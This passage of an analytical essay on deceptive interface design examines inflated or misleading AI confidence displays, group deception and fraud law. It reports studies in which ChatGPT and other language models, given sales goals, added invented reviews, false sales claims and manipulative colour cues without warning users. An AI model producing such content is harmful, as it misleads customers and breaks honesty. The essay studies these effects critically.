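The people who design the cataloguer's screen do not always think about what it will lead her to believe. Suppose a designer borrows a green badge from another product and puts it above a 60% confidence figure. He has no particular reason for choosing green, but cataloguers take it as a sign of approval and trust the recommendation too much. Nobody meant to mislead them, and researchers who study misleading screens disagree about whether the interface still deceived them.

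Researchers study deceptive design patterns, also called dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead or steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. An online shop might show a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero, or make a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel.

### Where the definitions put the deceiver

The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, by Gray, Kou and colleagues, quotes an early definition of his, which stresses that such interfaces "are not mistakes" and that their makers craft them carefully to trick people. His definition does not specify who those makers are. Gray and colleagues' own definition names designers, who use what they know about human behaviour and users' wishes to build deceptive functions that are not in the users' interest.

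Designers distinguish deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", which are poor solutions that people adopt through inexperience, such as a link labelled only "Click here!". *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) still treats intention as a key difference between the two. By that standard, the borrowed green badge is an anti-pattern, and nobody has deceived the cataloguers.

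Other definitions do not require intent. In later work, Gray and co-authors describe deceptive patterns as having unwanted consequences for users "regardless of designer's intent", and a California privacy law uses a similar phrase about a business's intent. Under such wording, the badge could be a deceptive pattern whatever the designer was thinking. Gray and Kou's group had already asked whether a pattern that some group of users consistently misunderstands, to their harm, should count as dark, and whether its designer becomes culpable on learning of the harm, but they did not settle either question.

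### What researchers know about designers' intentions

Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää, in *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, examined four of the most cited articles that classify deceptive patterns. All four describe designers acting with malicious intent. Some also mention outside pressure, lack of skill or accident, but the review found that the articles tend to state such explanations as fact without evidence. It gives a similar example from a 2021 workshop, whose organisers wrote that dark patterns are "generally defined" as intentional creations of designers and cited three studies, none of which had investigated what designers intended.

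Havinen and colleagues make the same complaint about the phrase "regardless of designer's intent". It is weaker there, because someone who defines a term by its effects does not need to show how often designers lack the intent to deceive. The complaint is fair, though, against anyone who claims that designers often mislead people by mistake.

Havinen and colleagues combine the four articles with other research to list three intentional and six unintentional ways deceptive patterns arise. The table gives an invented example of how each could put a green badge above a figure of 60%.

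| Route | How the badge gets there |
|---|---|
| Intentional: malice | The designer wants cataloguers to accept weak recommendations so that the tool looks successful |
| Intentional: weighing imperfect options | He knows that green flatters a 60%, but thinks it does little harm and other products do it |
| Intentional: outside pressure | A client insists on green |
| Unintentional: lack of skill | He cannot work out how to make the colour vary with the figure |
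| Unintentional: ignorance of user psychology | He does not know that people read green as approval |
| Unintentional: ignorance of ethical consequences | He knows that green increases acceptance, but has not considered what happens when the tool is wrong |
| Unintentional: wish to help | He wants hesitant cataloguers to benefit from good advice |
| Unintentional: accident | He copies the badge from a product where green meant "finished" |
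| Unintentional: users' interpretation | Green is the company's colour, and users take it for a verdict |

The wish to help seems to belong in the intentional half of the list. A designer who chooses green so that cataloguers will think more highly of a 60% recommendation intends that effect, even if his reasons are kind. When the engineer raised the figure to 80% for the cataloguer's benefit, his action would also count as unintentional under this scheme, although it meets the main intention-based definitions of deception. The list partly sorts designers by whether they meant harm, which is a different question from whether they meant to produce a false belief.

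It is also unclear who "the designer" is. Havinen and colleagues note that the literature does not say whether the word means one person, the team that built the product, or anyone responsible for a design choice. They suggest that "business intent" might sometimes be more accurate, though it would then be harder to know whom to train. In one study they cite, designers gave several non-malicious reasons for privacy-related patterns, including wanting to improve the product and not knowing better. But these are the designers' own accounts, and few people would tell an interviewer they had set out to trick users.

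Havinen and colleagues think that if a pattern arose from the way people used a product, against everyone's intentions, the technology would be the only actor, and a non-human one. But a badge in the company's green does no more than a green wall does. If users misread it, we can explain their mistake without an actor.

### Judging from the side of the person misled

Some robot ethicists argue that deception should be defined by whether someone ends up with a false belief, not by what anybody intended. One of their examples is Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to comfort older people. Its makers did not want anyone to think it was a real seal, but its appearance and movements lead some people to believe that it has feelings. By this definition, those people are deceived. So are people with dementia who receive baby dolls as therapy and come to believe the dolls are real babies,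 sometimes giving up their own beds for them. These ethicists also cite the viceroy butterfly, which is edible but has markings like those of the monarch, which birds have learned to avoid. The resemblance evolved without any intent to deceive.

This approach is practical because it doesn't depend on what a designer was thinking, which researchers seldom know. The cataloguer can say what she believed, and her mistake leaves her equally misinformed whether or not somebody planned it.

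One objection to saying that an interface can deceive unintentionally is that every misreading would then count as deception. An accurate 60% would deceive a cataloguer who took it to be the share of experts who agree with the tool. An accurate 90% would deceive nearly everyone if people treat it as lower than it is, as the formula used by Nizri, Azaria and colleagues implies.

The viceroy butterfly has its markings because they fool birds, so it supports the functional definition. The toymaker gave the doll its face to please children, and the belief that it is a real baby does not help explain why it looks that way. Only cases like the doll support the broader claim that causing a false belief is enough for deception, and that claim is hardest to accept in those cases.

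A defender could narrow the claim to misreadings that a developer should have foreseen. The ethicists who make the argument take a similar line on responsibility, holding that a robot can't be responsible for deceiving anyone, but that its developers and sellers bear some of the responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen. Foresight alone doesn't solve the problem, though, because a developer who has read about the formula can foresee that people will underrate an accurate 90%.

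A useful test is whether the display is true when read in the ordinary way, as the tool's chance of being right. The engineer's 80% is false on that reading, but an accurate 90% is true, even if it feels smaller than it should. The cataloguer who takes the figure as a poll of experts is not reading it in the ordinary way, unless so many users make the same mistake that it has become the ordinary reading.

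This rule still leaves open whether there is a deceiver. We say that a mirage deceives a traveller without looking for someone responsible. An interface can deceive in the same sense when nobody meant it to. This sense is weaker than the one in which the engineer deceives the cataloguer, and it does not imply that anyone is to blame.

### What users expect, what they see and what the software does

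Caragay, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dark Patterns*, offer a way to work out the ordinary reading. They describe software in terms of concepts, which are units of functionality with a clear purpose, such as a shopping cart or an upvote. Each concept can exist in three versions:

- The expected concept is what users think they are dealing with, based on their experience of similar products.
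- The observed concept is what the screen leads them to think the product does.
- The implemented concept is what the software actually does.

A design is dark for a given user if the observed or implemented concept differs from the expected one and the difference benefits the system's designer or owner to the user's detriment. Neither condition requires intent. Even a bug that stops some items from reaching a shopping cart could meet the first.

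In the hand-set case, the cataloguer expects a confidence figure to show how likely the tool is to be right, and the percentage labelled "confidence" on her screen fits that expectation. But the implemented concept is different, because the software shows whatever number the engineer's rule produces to influence her. Caragay and colleagues analyse fake scarcity in online shops in the same way. A shopper expects "only 3 left" to be the stock count, and the screen appears to show one, but the software displays an arbitrary number.

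The adjusted figure therefore meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who is using it. If the engineer is right about the benefits, the cataloguer classifies more paintings correctly, so the difference does not harm her, at least in that respect. But an expert who is right 55% of the time when she and the tool disagree would score lower if an inflated figure persuaded her to switch, while the developer would still gain a customer who follows the tool's advice. The same display could then be dark for her and acceptable for a beginner. She might also object to an inflated figure even if it improved her score, and Caragay and colleagues want the test to consider what users value.

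An adjustment that helps users differs from the helpful departure from expectations that Caragay and colleagues describe. In their example, an online shop includes shipping costs in the running total from the start, although shoppers expect to see them only at the end. Shoppers can see this change and get more accurate information from it, whereas the cataloguer gets less accurate information from the adjusted figure and cannot see the adjustment.

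Passing the test also does not show that a display is free of deception. Caragay and colleagues explain in a footnote that their framework deliberately does not use deception or manipulation to evaluate designs. They ask instead whether a design wrongs its users in a particular way. A display can pass because it helps the cataloguer and still give her a false belief about the tool.

Their comparison of two shopping sites suggests how a developer might keep some of the benefit honestly. Grove Collaborative, which sells household goods, puts suggested items in customers' carts and clearly tells them so. Some customers still call this sneaky, because they expect that only they can add things to a cart. Stitch Fix sends customers clothes that its stylists choose, and customers rarely seem to object, because the site starts with a style quiz and never presents a shopping cart. By the same reasoning,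 a small note saying "figures adjusted" beside an 80% would probably not work well, because the cataloguer already expects a percentage to be a probability. A scale labelled "how strongly we suggest you reconsider" would present a different concept, so a high value on it would not be a false probability. A developer would have to test whether it would change as many minds.

The framework also has a weakness when applied to confidence displays. It measures designs against current expectations, so a practice that becomes normal stops counting as a violation. Caragay and colleagues acknowledge this about social media newsfeeds, which give companies great freedom to choose what people see. If every decision aid inflated its figures and everybody knew it, users would expect a displayed 80% to be inflated. Not counting inflation as a violation seems right if people have learned to discount the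 figures, but it would be wrong if inflation were standard in the industry and users had never found out.

### A true 60% under a green badge

Two of Caragay and colleagues' principles apply to the reframed case. Faithfulness requires an interface to convey each value truthfully, and conventions require a familiar symbol to keep its usual meaning. The 60% is faithful, but a green "strong match" badge may break the convention that green means "go ahead", and the designer can break it without knowing.

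A bar can mislead just as easily, because how full it looks depends on where its scale starts and ends. The table shows this for a 60% estimate.

| Scale of the bar | How full the bar looks |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 60% |
| 50% to 100% | 20% |
| 0% to 65% | 92% |
| 50% to 65% | 67% |

Someone could choose the third scale to make weak advice look strong. A charting program could also produce it by automatically ending the scale at the highest value in the data, since this tool has never been more than 65% confident. No alternative is obviously neutral. The auction house's tool chooses between two periods, so it never recommends an answer with an estimate below 50%. A designer could reasonably start the bar at 50%, which would make the same 60% look weak.

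Whether the nearly full bar deceives the cataloguer depends on what she takes it to mean. She is wrong if she thinks the tool's confidence is close to certainty, but right if she thinks it is about as high as it ever gets, which she could not learn from the number alone. "Strong match" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean strong compared with the tool's other recommendations or strong enough to overrule an expert.

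The accurate number also limits the damage, because if the insurers ask how sure the tool was, she will say 60%, and the valuation will not be inflated. She may have given the advice too much weight without holding any false belief that she could state. Baroni and colleagues connect deceptive patterns with the framing effect, in which people draw different conclusions from the same information depending on its presentation. When a badge works only this way, "manipulation" or "steering" describes it better than "deception".

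### When a test chooses the layout

Companies often choose between designs with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to one of two versions of a page and keep the version that does better on some measure. Suppose the tool's developer compares a plain 60% with the same 60% under a green badge. For each version, it collects 1,000 cases in which the cataloguer first disagreed with the tool. Cataloguers switch to the tool's answer 30% of the time with the plain figure and 70% with the badge.

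If the tool is right in 60% of these cases, and cataloguers are no more likely to switch when it is right, they get 460 correct answers with the plain figure and 540 with the badge. But the tool may do worse on the paintings where an expert disagrees with it. If it is right in only 45% of the disagreements, they get 520 correct answers with the plain figure and 480 with the badge. A team that measures accuracy would keep the badge only in the first case, but a team that measures how often people accept the advice would keep it in both.

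The person who draws the badge may produce six versions with no opinion about which would mislead, and a test then selects one. The winning badge stays on the screen because of its effect on users, much as the viceroy butterfly keeps its markings because of their effect on birds. If the badge wins by making cataloguers think the tool is more reliable than it is, the testing process fits the functional definition of deception fairly well, even if nobody on the team wants users to be mistaken. The process does not fit that definition if the badge wins only because it is easier to notice than small grey type.

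The team cannot tell these explanations apart from the test alone, because the test records whether people switched, not what they believed. The team could ask users how often they expect recommendations with this badge to be right. If users overestimate how often they are right, a team that keeps the badge can no longer say that nobody meant to deceive, just as a designer who has seen the fitted curve cannot.

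### When a language model writes the page

People now also ask language models to design web pages, and *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this can produce deceptive patterns that nobody requested. The researchers recruited people online to build pages for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT. Each participant first asked for a basic page, then twice asked the model to improve it for the business, for example by getting more people to buy the shop's own shoe or sign up for its newsletter. The researchers kept only participants whose requests were neutral, meaning the requests did not name page elements such as buttons, say what to do with them, or use words such as "force".

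The researchers also removed incomplete and invalid submissions, which left 20 of the 50 participants. Six of the 20 first pages contained deceptive patterns, and all 20 final pages did, with an average of five each. They included invented customer reviews, limited-time offers and doubtful discounts. For one page, ChatGPT proposed the message "Over 10,000 units sold!" and explained that people are often guided by what others buy. ChatGPT never warned participants about the patterns, and only four raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications.

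The study had no group that revised its pages without a sales goal, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the goal and how much from repeated revision. Some of the patterns are mild, such as listing the shop's own shoe first. Because the shop didn't exist, any customer review had to be invented. A real owner who had sold 40 pairs and published "Over 10,000 units sold!" would know the claim was false, and would become the deceiver by publishing it. A badge that a model adds to a confidence display is harder to catch, because whoever approves the page may not know how users will read it.

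Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, prompted four language models directly, without human participants. The models generated 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as search panels and membership forms, and four people trained in interaction design labelled the results. At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the parts, including every banner advertising deals but just 5.6% of search panels. Compared with instructions that stated no priorities, those with business goals such as maximising sales raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, and those based on good usability lowered it by 5.8 points.

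Using colour to steer people was among the most common strategies, and the labellers recorded it 226 times. The models' explanations often justified red as a way to create urgency or green as a way to create a positive association. But the researchers' categories cover much more than designs that create false beliefs. A bright green "buy" button may influence a shopper without telling her anything untrue. The labellers also counted sign-up forms that lacked a privacy policy, although a model asked to produce a single form might reasonably leave the policy for elsewhere on the page. The 55.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would mislead anyone.

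Chen and colleagues asked for the explanations because the same colour can be harmless or manipulative, depending on why it is there. They used the answers to infer the models' intentions, but that inference is doubtful, because a model trained on a great deal of marketing advice can give a marketing reason for a green button whether or not that reason influenced the code. The explanations matter more for their effect on the people who read them. A developer who reads that the model made the badge green to create a positive association, and then puts it above a figure of 60%, does so knowing its likely effect.

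People can also influence the result through the instructions they give the model. In a second study of 216 more components, Chen and colleagues compared several instructions meant to reduce deceptive designs. Asking the model to respect human values worked best, even better than telling it to avoid deceptive designs.

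## Can several people deceive together when none of them does alone?

A green badge can mislead people because nobody thought about its effect. A confidence figure can also mislead them when several people have each thought about only part of it. Suppose a company makes a tool that helps dermatologists tell psoriasis from eczema, and four parties shape its display:

- The product lead asks for better joint accuracy, meaning more correct diagnoses from doctor and tool together. She leaves the method to others.
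- The data scientist fits a rule to records of how doctors respond to advice. He has plotted the curve and knows that it turns an estimate of 60% into 80%. He expects the screen to show a bar running from "weak" to "strong", and thinks of his output as positions on that bar.
- The interface writer receives the output as percentages and assumes that they are the model's estimates. She puts the word "confidence" beside them because she wants doctors to know how likely the tool is to be right.
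- The hospital buys the tool and tells its doctors that the figure shows how sure the tool is. Nobody there knows about the rule.

A doctor who was leaning towards eczema sees "Psoriasis, confidence 80%" and changes her diagnosis. She expects about 20 in 100 such recommendations to be wrong, but 40 are.

| | Knows about the adjustment | Wants doctors to take the figure as the chance of being right | Acts | Addresses the doctor |
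|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product lead | No | Has not thought about it | Sets the goal | No |
| Data scientist | Yes | No | Produces the figure | No |
| Interface writer | No | Yes | Labels the figure | Yes, through the label |
| Hospital | No | Yes | Supplies the tool | Yes, in its instructions |

All four want better diagnoses, but sharing that aim doesn't make any of them a deceiver on the intention-based definitions. The data scientist knows that 80% is not the tool's chance of being right, but he doesn't intend anyone to read it that way. The writer does intend that reading, but she believes it is correct. If they had agreed to mislead the doctor, they would be joint deceivers, like a forger and a courier who both know what the letter is for. They made no such agreement, but the doctor ends up with the same belief as if one person had set out to deceive her.

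### The company as the deceiver

Perhaps the company deceives the doctor even though none of its staff does. People often talk about companies this way, for example when they say that Volkswagen lied about its cars' emissions. To take such talk literally, we need to know what it means for a company to state, believe and intend something.

Marsili (2023) argues in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* that a group can assert something through a spokesperson who says it explicitly, presents it as true and has the authority to commit the group to it. The writer has authority over the words on the screen, so the company has plausibly asserted that the tool is 80% confident. The explicit statement matters because a group can also mislead without lying. Marsili imagines Nicotella, an e-cigarette maker whose board knows that the batteries can explode but advertises only that the smoke is safe. A company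 that knowingly put a flattering badge beside an accurate 60% would similarly mislead without lying.

It is harder to say what the company believes. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) quotes a definition proposed by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, under which a group lies if it states something, believes it to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. In the example, the data scientist believes that 80% is not the true chance of being right, and the writer believes that it is.

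Some philosophers think that a group can believe something that none of its members believes. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes their example of a jury that may not consider hearsay. Hearsay convinces each juror that the defendant is guilty, but the jury believes he is innocent based on the evidence it may use.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can be agents in their own right, with views that may differ from their members' views. Voting can produce such a difference. Suppose the three colleagues at the company meet before the release and vote on three questions whose answers together settle a fourth.

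| | Does the rule inflate the figures? | Will doctors take them at face value? | Will hospitals get the version with the rule? | Will the release mislead doctors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product lead | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data scientist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Interface writer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Pettit calls this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma. If the company forms its view from the majority answers to the first three questions, it must conclude that the release will mislead doctors, although all three colleagues think it won't. If it then releases the tool unchanged because the false belief improves diagnoses, the company looks like a deceiver but none of its members does.

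Hormio would resist this. She holds that a group believes something only if a significant proportion of its "operative members", the people with authority over the matter, believe it in their roles or believe something close enough to accept it. Lackey has a related worry about letting a group choose its beliefs by agreement. In a case described on Oxford University Press's blog, the directors of Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and linked to cancer, but agree to adopt the opposite as the company's position. If their agreement settled what the company believes, its advertisements would be sincere. Managers who knew that a display was inflated could likewise vote to regard it as accurate.

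If a group's beliefs depend only on what its members think, we need to know whose thoughts count. Marsili's test for a false assertion is whether the group is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. Suppose the data scientist is 5% confident that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, the writer is 95% confident and the product lead is 70% confident. The average is 57%, so the company is more confident that its figure is right than wrong. If only the data scientist has authority over what the figures mean, the company's confidence is 5% and it is making a claim it thinks is false. Marsili leaves open how to combine the attitudes of members who disagree.

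Hormio considers cases where a spokesperson disagrees with the rest of an organisation. Her example is the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who announced in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years. She argues that an honest group statement must fit what the group knows, unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change, and that the group must have formed its position in good faith. A spokesperson can therefore be sincere while the group lies. The writer's label isn't an honest group statement by this standard, because it conflicts with what the data scientist knows and nobody has explained the conflict. It need not be a lie, though, because Hormio doesn't claim that every statement that fails the standard is a lie, and the company may simply be confused.

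Intention is the hardest condition for the company to meet. Floridi (2016) points out in *Faultless responsibility* that if Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and together they cause a third, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause the third. The data scientist meant to raise the figure and the writer meant doctors to take it at face value, but neither meant doctors to believe something false. In the original example, the company also never held a meeting at which it could have adopted that aim.

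Marsili avoids this difficulty by dropping the intention to deceive from his definition of lying. He imagines Volkswagen's lawyers advising it to keep denying what everybody knows, because an admission would allow convictions. The denial would be a lie even though it isn't meant to fool anyone. This is a reasonable account of lying, but it can't show that the company deceived the doctor.

A further problem arises if the data scientist resigns and nobody reads his notes. The display goes on misleading doctors, but on Hormio's account the company no longer believes that its figures are inflated, because no member does. It would be strange if a company could stop being a deceiver by losing an employee. A defender could reply that a company also knows what is in its files. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) similarly argues that Lackey's theory may let groups escape the charge of lying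 and so evade responsibility.

The functional definition, which requires neither beliefs nor intentions, applies better to the company. If the company refits the rule whenever doctors learn to discount the figures, it keeps producing false beliefs because they serve its goal, regardless of who works there. There is much less reason to treat the company as a system that deceives if it fitted the rule once and has ignored the results since.

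### A deception without a deceiver

Floridi's term "distributed moral action" offers another way to describe the example. It refers to a good or evil outcome that arises from a network of agents (people, programs or mixed teams) whose separate acts are morally neutral. A familiar case is a shared pasture ruined by overuse, though no single visit does noticeable harm.

Floridi compares ethics to cooking, where one can focus on the cook, the cooking or what is cooked. Theories about character and intention concentrate on the cook. He wants ethics to also cover whether the person affected ends up better or worse off, whatever anyone intended. In the dermatologist's case, this means starting from her false belief and tracing it back to the acts that produced it.

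Floridi doesn't discuss deception here, and his account leaves open whether the outcome is bad and whether it counts as deception. The doctor now makes more correct diagnoses but has a false belief about the tool. Floridi says that his method works with whatever values people bring to it, so the company can't use it alone to decide whether the better diagnoses make up for the false belief. The outcome is deception on an effect-based definition, because the doctor's false belief is enough, but not on an intention-based one, because the company's staff misled her by accident.

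Floridi's description also depends on each person's ignorance. Suppose the data scientist mentions the rule to the writer, who keeps the label because doctors respond well to it. She knows that the figure is false, wants doctors to believe it and presents it to them, so she is a deceiver on all the intention-based definitions. Her act is no longer neutral, so the outcome no longer fits the description, although nothing on the doctor's screen has changed.

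Suppose instead that the data scientist sees the finished screen, realises that doctors will misread it and says nothing. Under the definition that covers omissions, he deceives them if he intentionally lets them misread it. The "no deceiver" answer therefore fits the original example, but it may be wrong once colleagues talk to one another.

### Smaller faults in many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson observes that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He calls this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, later applied the idea to computing.

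Thompson rejects two common solutions. Hierarchical responsibility would place the blame on the product lead because she was in charge, although she never saw the rule. Collective responsibility would place it on the whole group, including people who did nothing wrong. He prefers personal responsibility, which depends on what each person caused and whether they did so willingly. Applied to the dermatology tool, this approach finds several faults, all of them less serious than deceiving:

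- The product lead set a target for accuracy without also requiring that the displayed figures be true.
- The data scientist passed on numbers between 0 and 100 without saying what they meant, though it was easy to guess that somebody would take them for probabilities.
- The writer told doctors what the figures meant without asking the person who produced them.
- The hospital repeated the claim to its staff without checking it.

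This answer still applies when the facts change. If the data scientist had sent a clear note about the rule and the writer had not opened it, the data scientist would be less at fault and the writer more. If she had read the note and kept the label, her fault would be deception. We can make these judgments without deciding what a company believes.

It works less well when everybody has been reasonably careful. Suppose the data scientist documents the rule, the writer asks the product lead about the figures and gets an honest but mistaken answer, and the hospital checks 20 recommendations marked 80%, of which 14 are right. That check is weak evidence either way, because a tool that is right 60% of the time would get at least 14 right about a quarter of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time would get 14 or fewer right about a fifth of the time. The doctor's belief is just as false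 in this case, though there may be no fault worth mentioning.

### Who decides what goes on the screen

How much blame each person deserves also depends on how much they control. In *Ethical Tensions in UX Design Practice*, Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig (2023) studied this with 22 professionals who design websites and apps. In eight groups, the participants designed ways to collect email addresses for either a human rights charity or a fast-fashion shop, then discussed their choices. They described responsibility as shared, relying on legal departments to keep designs within the law and on developers to say what was feasible and what it would cost. But they agreed unanimously that the client, or the main person commissioning the work, was responsible for the design choices.

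Two freelancers said it is hard to turn down work when they have bills to pay. One thought she might accept a project but refuse the objectionable part and let the client find someone else to do it. That might keep her conscience clear, but it wouldn't protect users. Participants also struggled to foresee unintended effects of their designs, even when the researchers asked about them.

A more recent survey gives a different impression of designers' power. Silvennoinen, Havinen and colleagues (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns*, questioned 34 designers in Finland. Twenty-three rated their power over design decisions in their latest web project at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Even so, some reported using deceptive patterns under pressure from product owners or other stakeholders, and one wrote of such a case, "I hate it". Seven said their company had a policy on these patterns, half said it had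 none, and another seven didn't know.

The two findings may be compatible. Most of the Finnish respondents worked in-house and had more than ten years' experience, so they may have had more say than a freelancer does. A designer can also control the layout without controlling the goal it serves, much as the writer chooses the label but has no say in the accuracy target. Both samples were small and made up almost entirely of designers, who may find it easier to hold clients responsible. Neither study asked clients or data scientists for their views, and neither dealt with confidence figures. Silvennoinen and colleagues conclude that it is unclear who is, or should be, responsible for ethical design in such teams.

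### Responsibility without finding the deceiver

One objection is that dividing agency among several people lets all of them escape blame. The data scientist can blame the label, the writer can blame the data, the product lead can say she only asked for accuracy, and the hospital can say it trusted its supplier. If companies can avoid a charge of deception by keeping their teams apart, they have a reason to do so. Courts face a related problem when a company's employees each know only part of the truth.

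If a manager deliberately keeps the writer uninformed so that the label will be sincere, the manager is deceiving people through an honest writer. The objection is stronger when the writer is uninformed by accident. Floridi shares the concern, warning that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He proposes holding every agent who contributed to a bad outcome fully responsible for it by default, regardless of intention.

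Floridi's model is back propagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks. The training procedure measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards to adjust the connections that contributed to it. For a group of people, one would identify the bad outcome, trace everyone who helped to cause it, hold each of them responsible, correct the outcome and repeat until it is satisfactory. Anyone who can show that they weren't involved is excused. Floridi also borrows from strict liability, the legal rule that makes someone, such as an animal's owner, answer for damage without proof of fault. Responsibility stays with the individuals and does not move to the group as a separate entity. The agents must be able to learn and change their behaviour, so a fixed adjustment rule would not qualify, though Floridi allows that some artificial agents can do this.

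Two Dutch court cases show how the default can vary. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. Boats on the river Merwede could moor up to three abreast. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

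The company's staff are more like the cyclists. The data scientist could have explained the figures in a sentence, the writer could have asked one question, and the product lead could have required a comparison of displayed confidence with actual results. The hospital is more like one of the boats already moored, since it cannot see the rule and would need many confirmed diagnoses to detect it. Floridi accepts that responsibility can vary with people's ability to avoid the outcome, which would give the hospital a smaller share.

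The obvious objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have foreseen. Floridi concedes that this is sometimes tragic. Otherwise, he thinks the unfairness is at least partly offset if everybody knows the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists do, because the rule is meant more to prevent harm than to punish. He also admits that people may become too cautious. A data scientist who could be held fully responsible for any misleading display might refuse to work on confidence figures at all, including honest ones that help doctors. A successful executive can also challenge a bad decision more easily than a junior employee or a freelancer with bills to pay.

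Thompson's approach seems better for deciding whom to blame, because it considers what each person did willingly. Floridi's is more useful for getting the display corrected, because the company can fix it before anyone has proved who knew what. The two approaches can be combined if the company owes the doctors an immediate correction and considers individual blame afterwards.

Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues suggest measures such as ethical impact assessments and records of the design process. For a confidence display, the record could state the rule for adjusting the figures, how often answers at each displayed figure turn out to be right, and who approved the label. Everyone from the product lead to the hospital would receive it before release. After reading it, none of them could leave the display unchanged out of ignorance. The label's writer would have to change it or knowingly give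 doctors a false figure, and the hospital would have to tell its doctors what 80% meant.

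## Whom does the law hold to have deceived?

Suppose the dermatologist learns that the tool's answers marked 80% are right 60% of the time, and her hospital sues the company. To prove fraud, the hospital would have to show that somebody was dishonest. Most consumer protection law requires only that the display was likely to mislead people. No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about a confidence figure that a designer adjusted for the user's benefit, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about houses, trading software and online subscriptions.

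### Fraud and the well-meaning engineer

The House of Lords set the modern English test for fraud in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. They honestly thought official consent was a formality, but the authorities later refused it for most of the route. The Lords held that this was not fraud, because a false statement is fraudulent only if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it is true, or does not care whether it is true.

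The engineer who set the 80% by hand knew it was false. His kind motive would not excuse him, because the Lords said that motive is immaterial to fraud and that the speaker need not intend injury. A designer who suspects that her fitted rule exaggerates, and avoids checking, does not believe the figures are true. The law therefore treats her as Carson's definition does, not as the traditional one does. A designer who honestly believes the figures are accurate is in the same position as the tramway directors.

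However, a person who sues for deceit must also have acted on the false statement and lost something as a result. A cataloguer whose classifications improved has no loss to claim. An auction house might have one if the 80% led it to insure a Romantic canvas as Baroque and pay too high a premium. The developer would probably reply that the house gained more on other canvases, and it is unclear whether a court would count those gains.

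### When one person speaks and another knows

English courts have also faced a case like the dermatology company's, in which one person made the false statement and another knew the facts. In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), the owner of a house knew there was a brothel next door. His agent, who did not know, told a prospective tenant there was nothing objectionable about the house. The tenant refused to move in and the owner sued him. The court held that the owner's knowledge and the agent's innocent statement did not together amount to fraud. The judges said the tenant would have had a defence if the owner had authorised the statement or purposely kept the agent ignorant.

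The Court of Appeal confirmed that approach in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952). The buyers had paid £2,400 for a bungalow after the seller's agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared, and the building turned out to have settled four times before. Strain, the seller, knew facts that made the statement false, but did not know that Skinner had made it. The buyers argued that a principal and his agent are one person in law, so the court could combine Strain's knowledge with Skinner's words. The judges refused to combine them. Lord Justice Romer reasoned that a claim for deceit cannot succeed against people innocent of fraud, and that the law recognises nothing between fraud and innocence.

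The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had studied the problem as a barrister and distinguished an "innocent division" of the ingredients of fraud, as in the bungalow case, from a "fraudulent division", in which the principal deliberately keeps his agent uninformed, hoping the agent will say something false. The principal is liable for a fraudulent division, and a manager who deliberately kept the interface writer uninformed would be too. Devlin considered whether Strain had done something similar and acquitted him "with reservations".

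At the 1951 trial of *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin also explained that deceit requires a person to be fully conscious of the relevant fact. It is not enough that he was once told it and "pigeon-holed" it in his memory. So if it has never occurred to the data scientist that doctors will read his figure as a probability, he does not consciously know that anyone is telling them something false.

These rulings leave a gap that a company could exploit by keeping its teams apart, though the gap may be narrower than it looks. Strain was an individual rather than a company, and Lord Justice Singleton remarked that if an officer of a company writes something untrue while many other officers know the facts, a court may well find that he did not believe it or was reckless. The interface writer's ignorance would be harder to believe if the rule had come up at every weekly meeting than if only one colleague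 had seen the curve.

The buyers in 1951 also wanted to argue negligence, but an earlier decision prevented it. English law has since changed. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party who makes a contract because of the other side's false statement can claim damages for a resulting loss, unless the other side proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. If the company's sales material said that the figure was the tool's chance of being right, the hospital could claim under the Act without proving that anyone was dishonest. The company would struggle to prove reasonable grounds because its own data scientist had plotted the curve.

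### Whose mind counts when software acts

In the bungalow case a person spoke to the buyers, whereas the cataloguer gets her false figure from software that runs months after the engineer finished it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge matters in such a situation.

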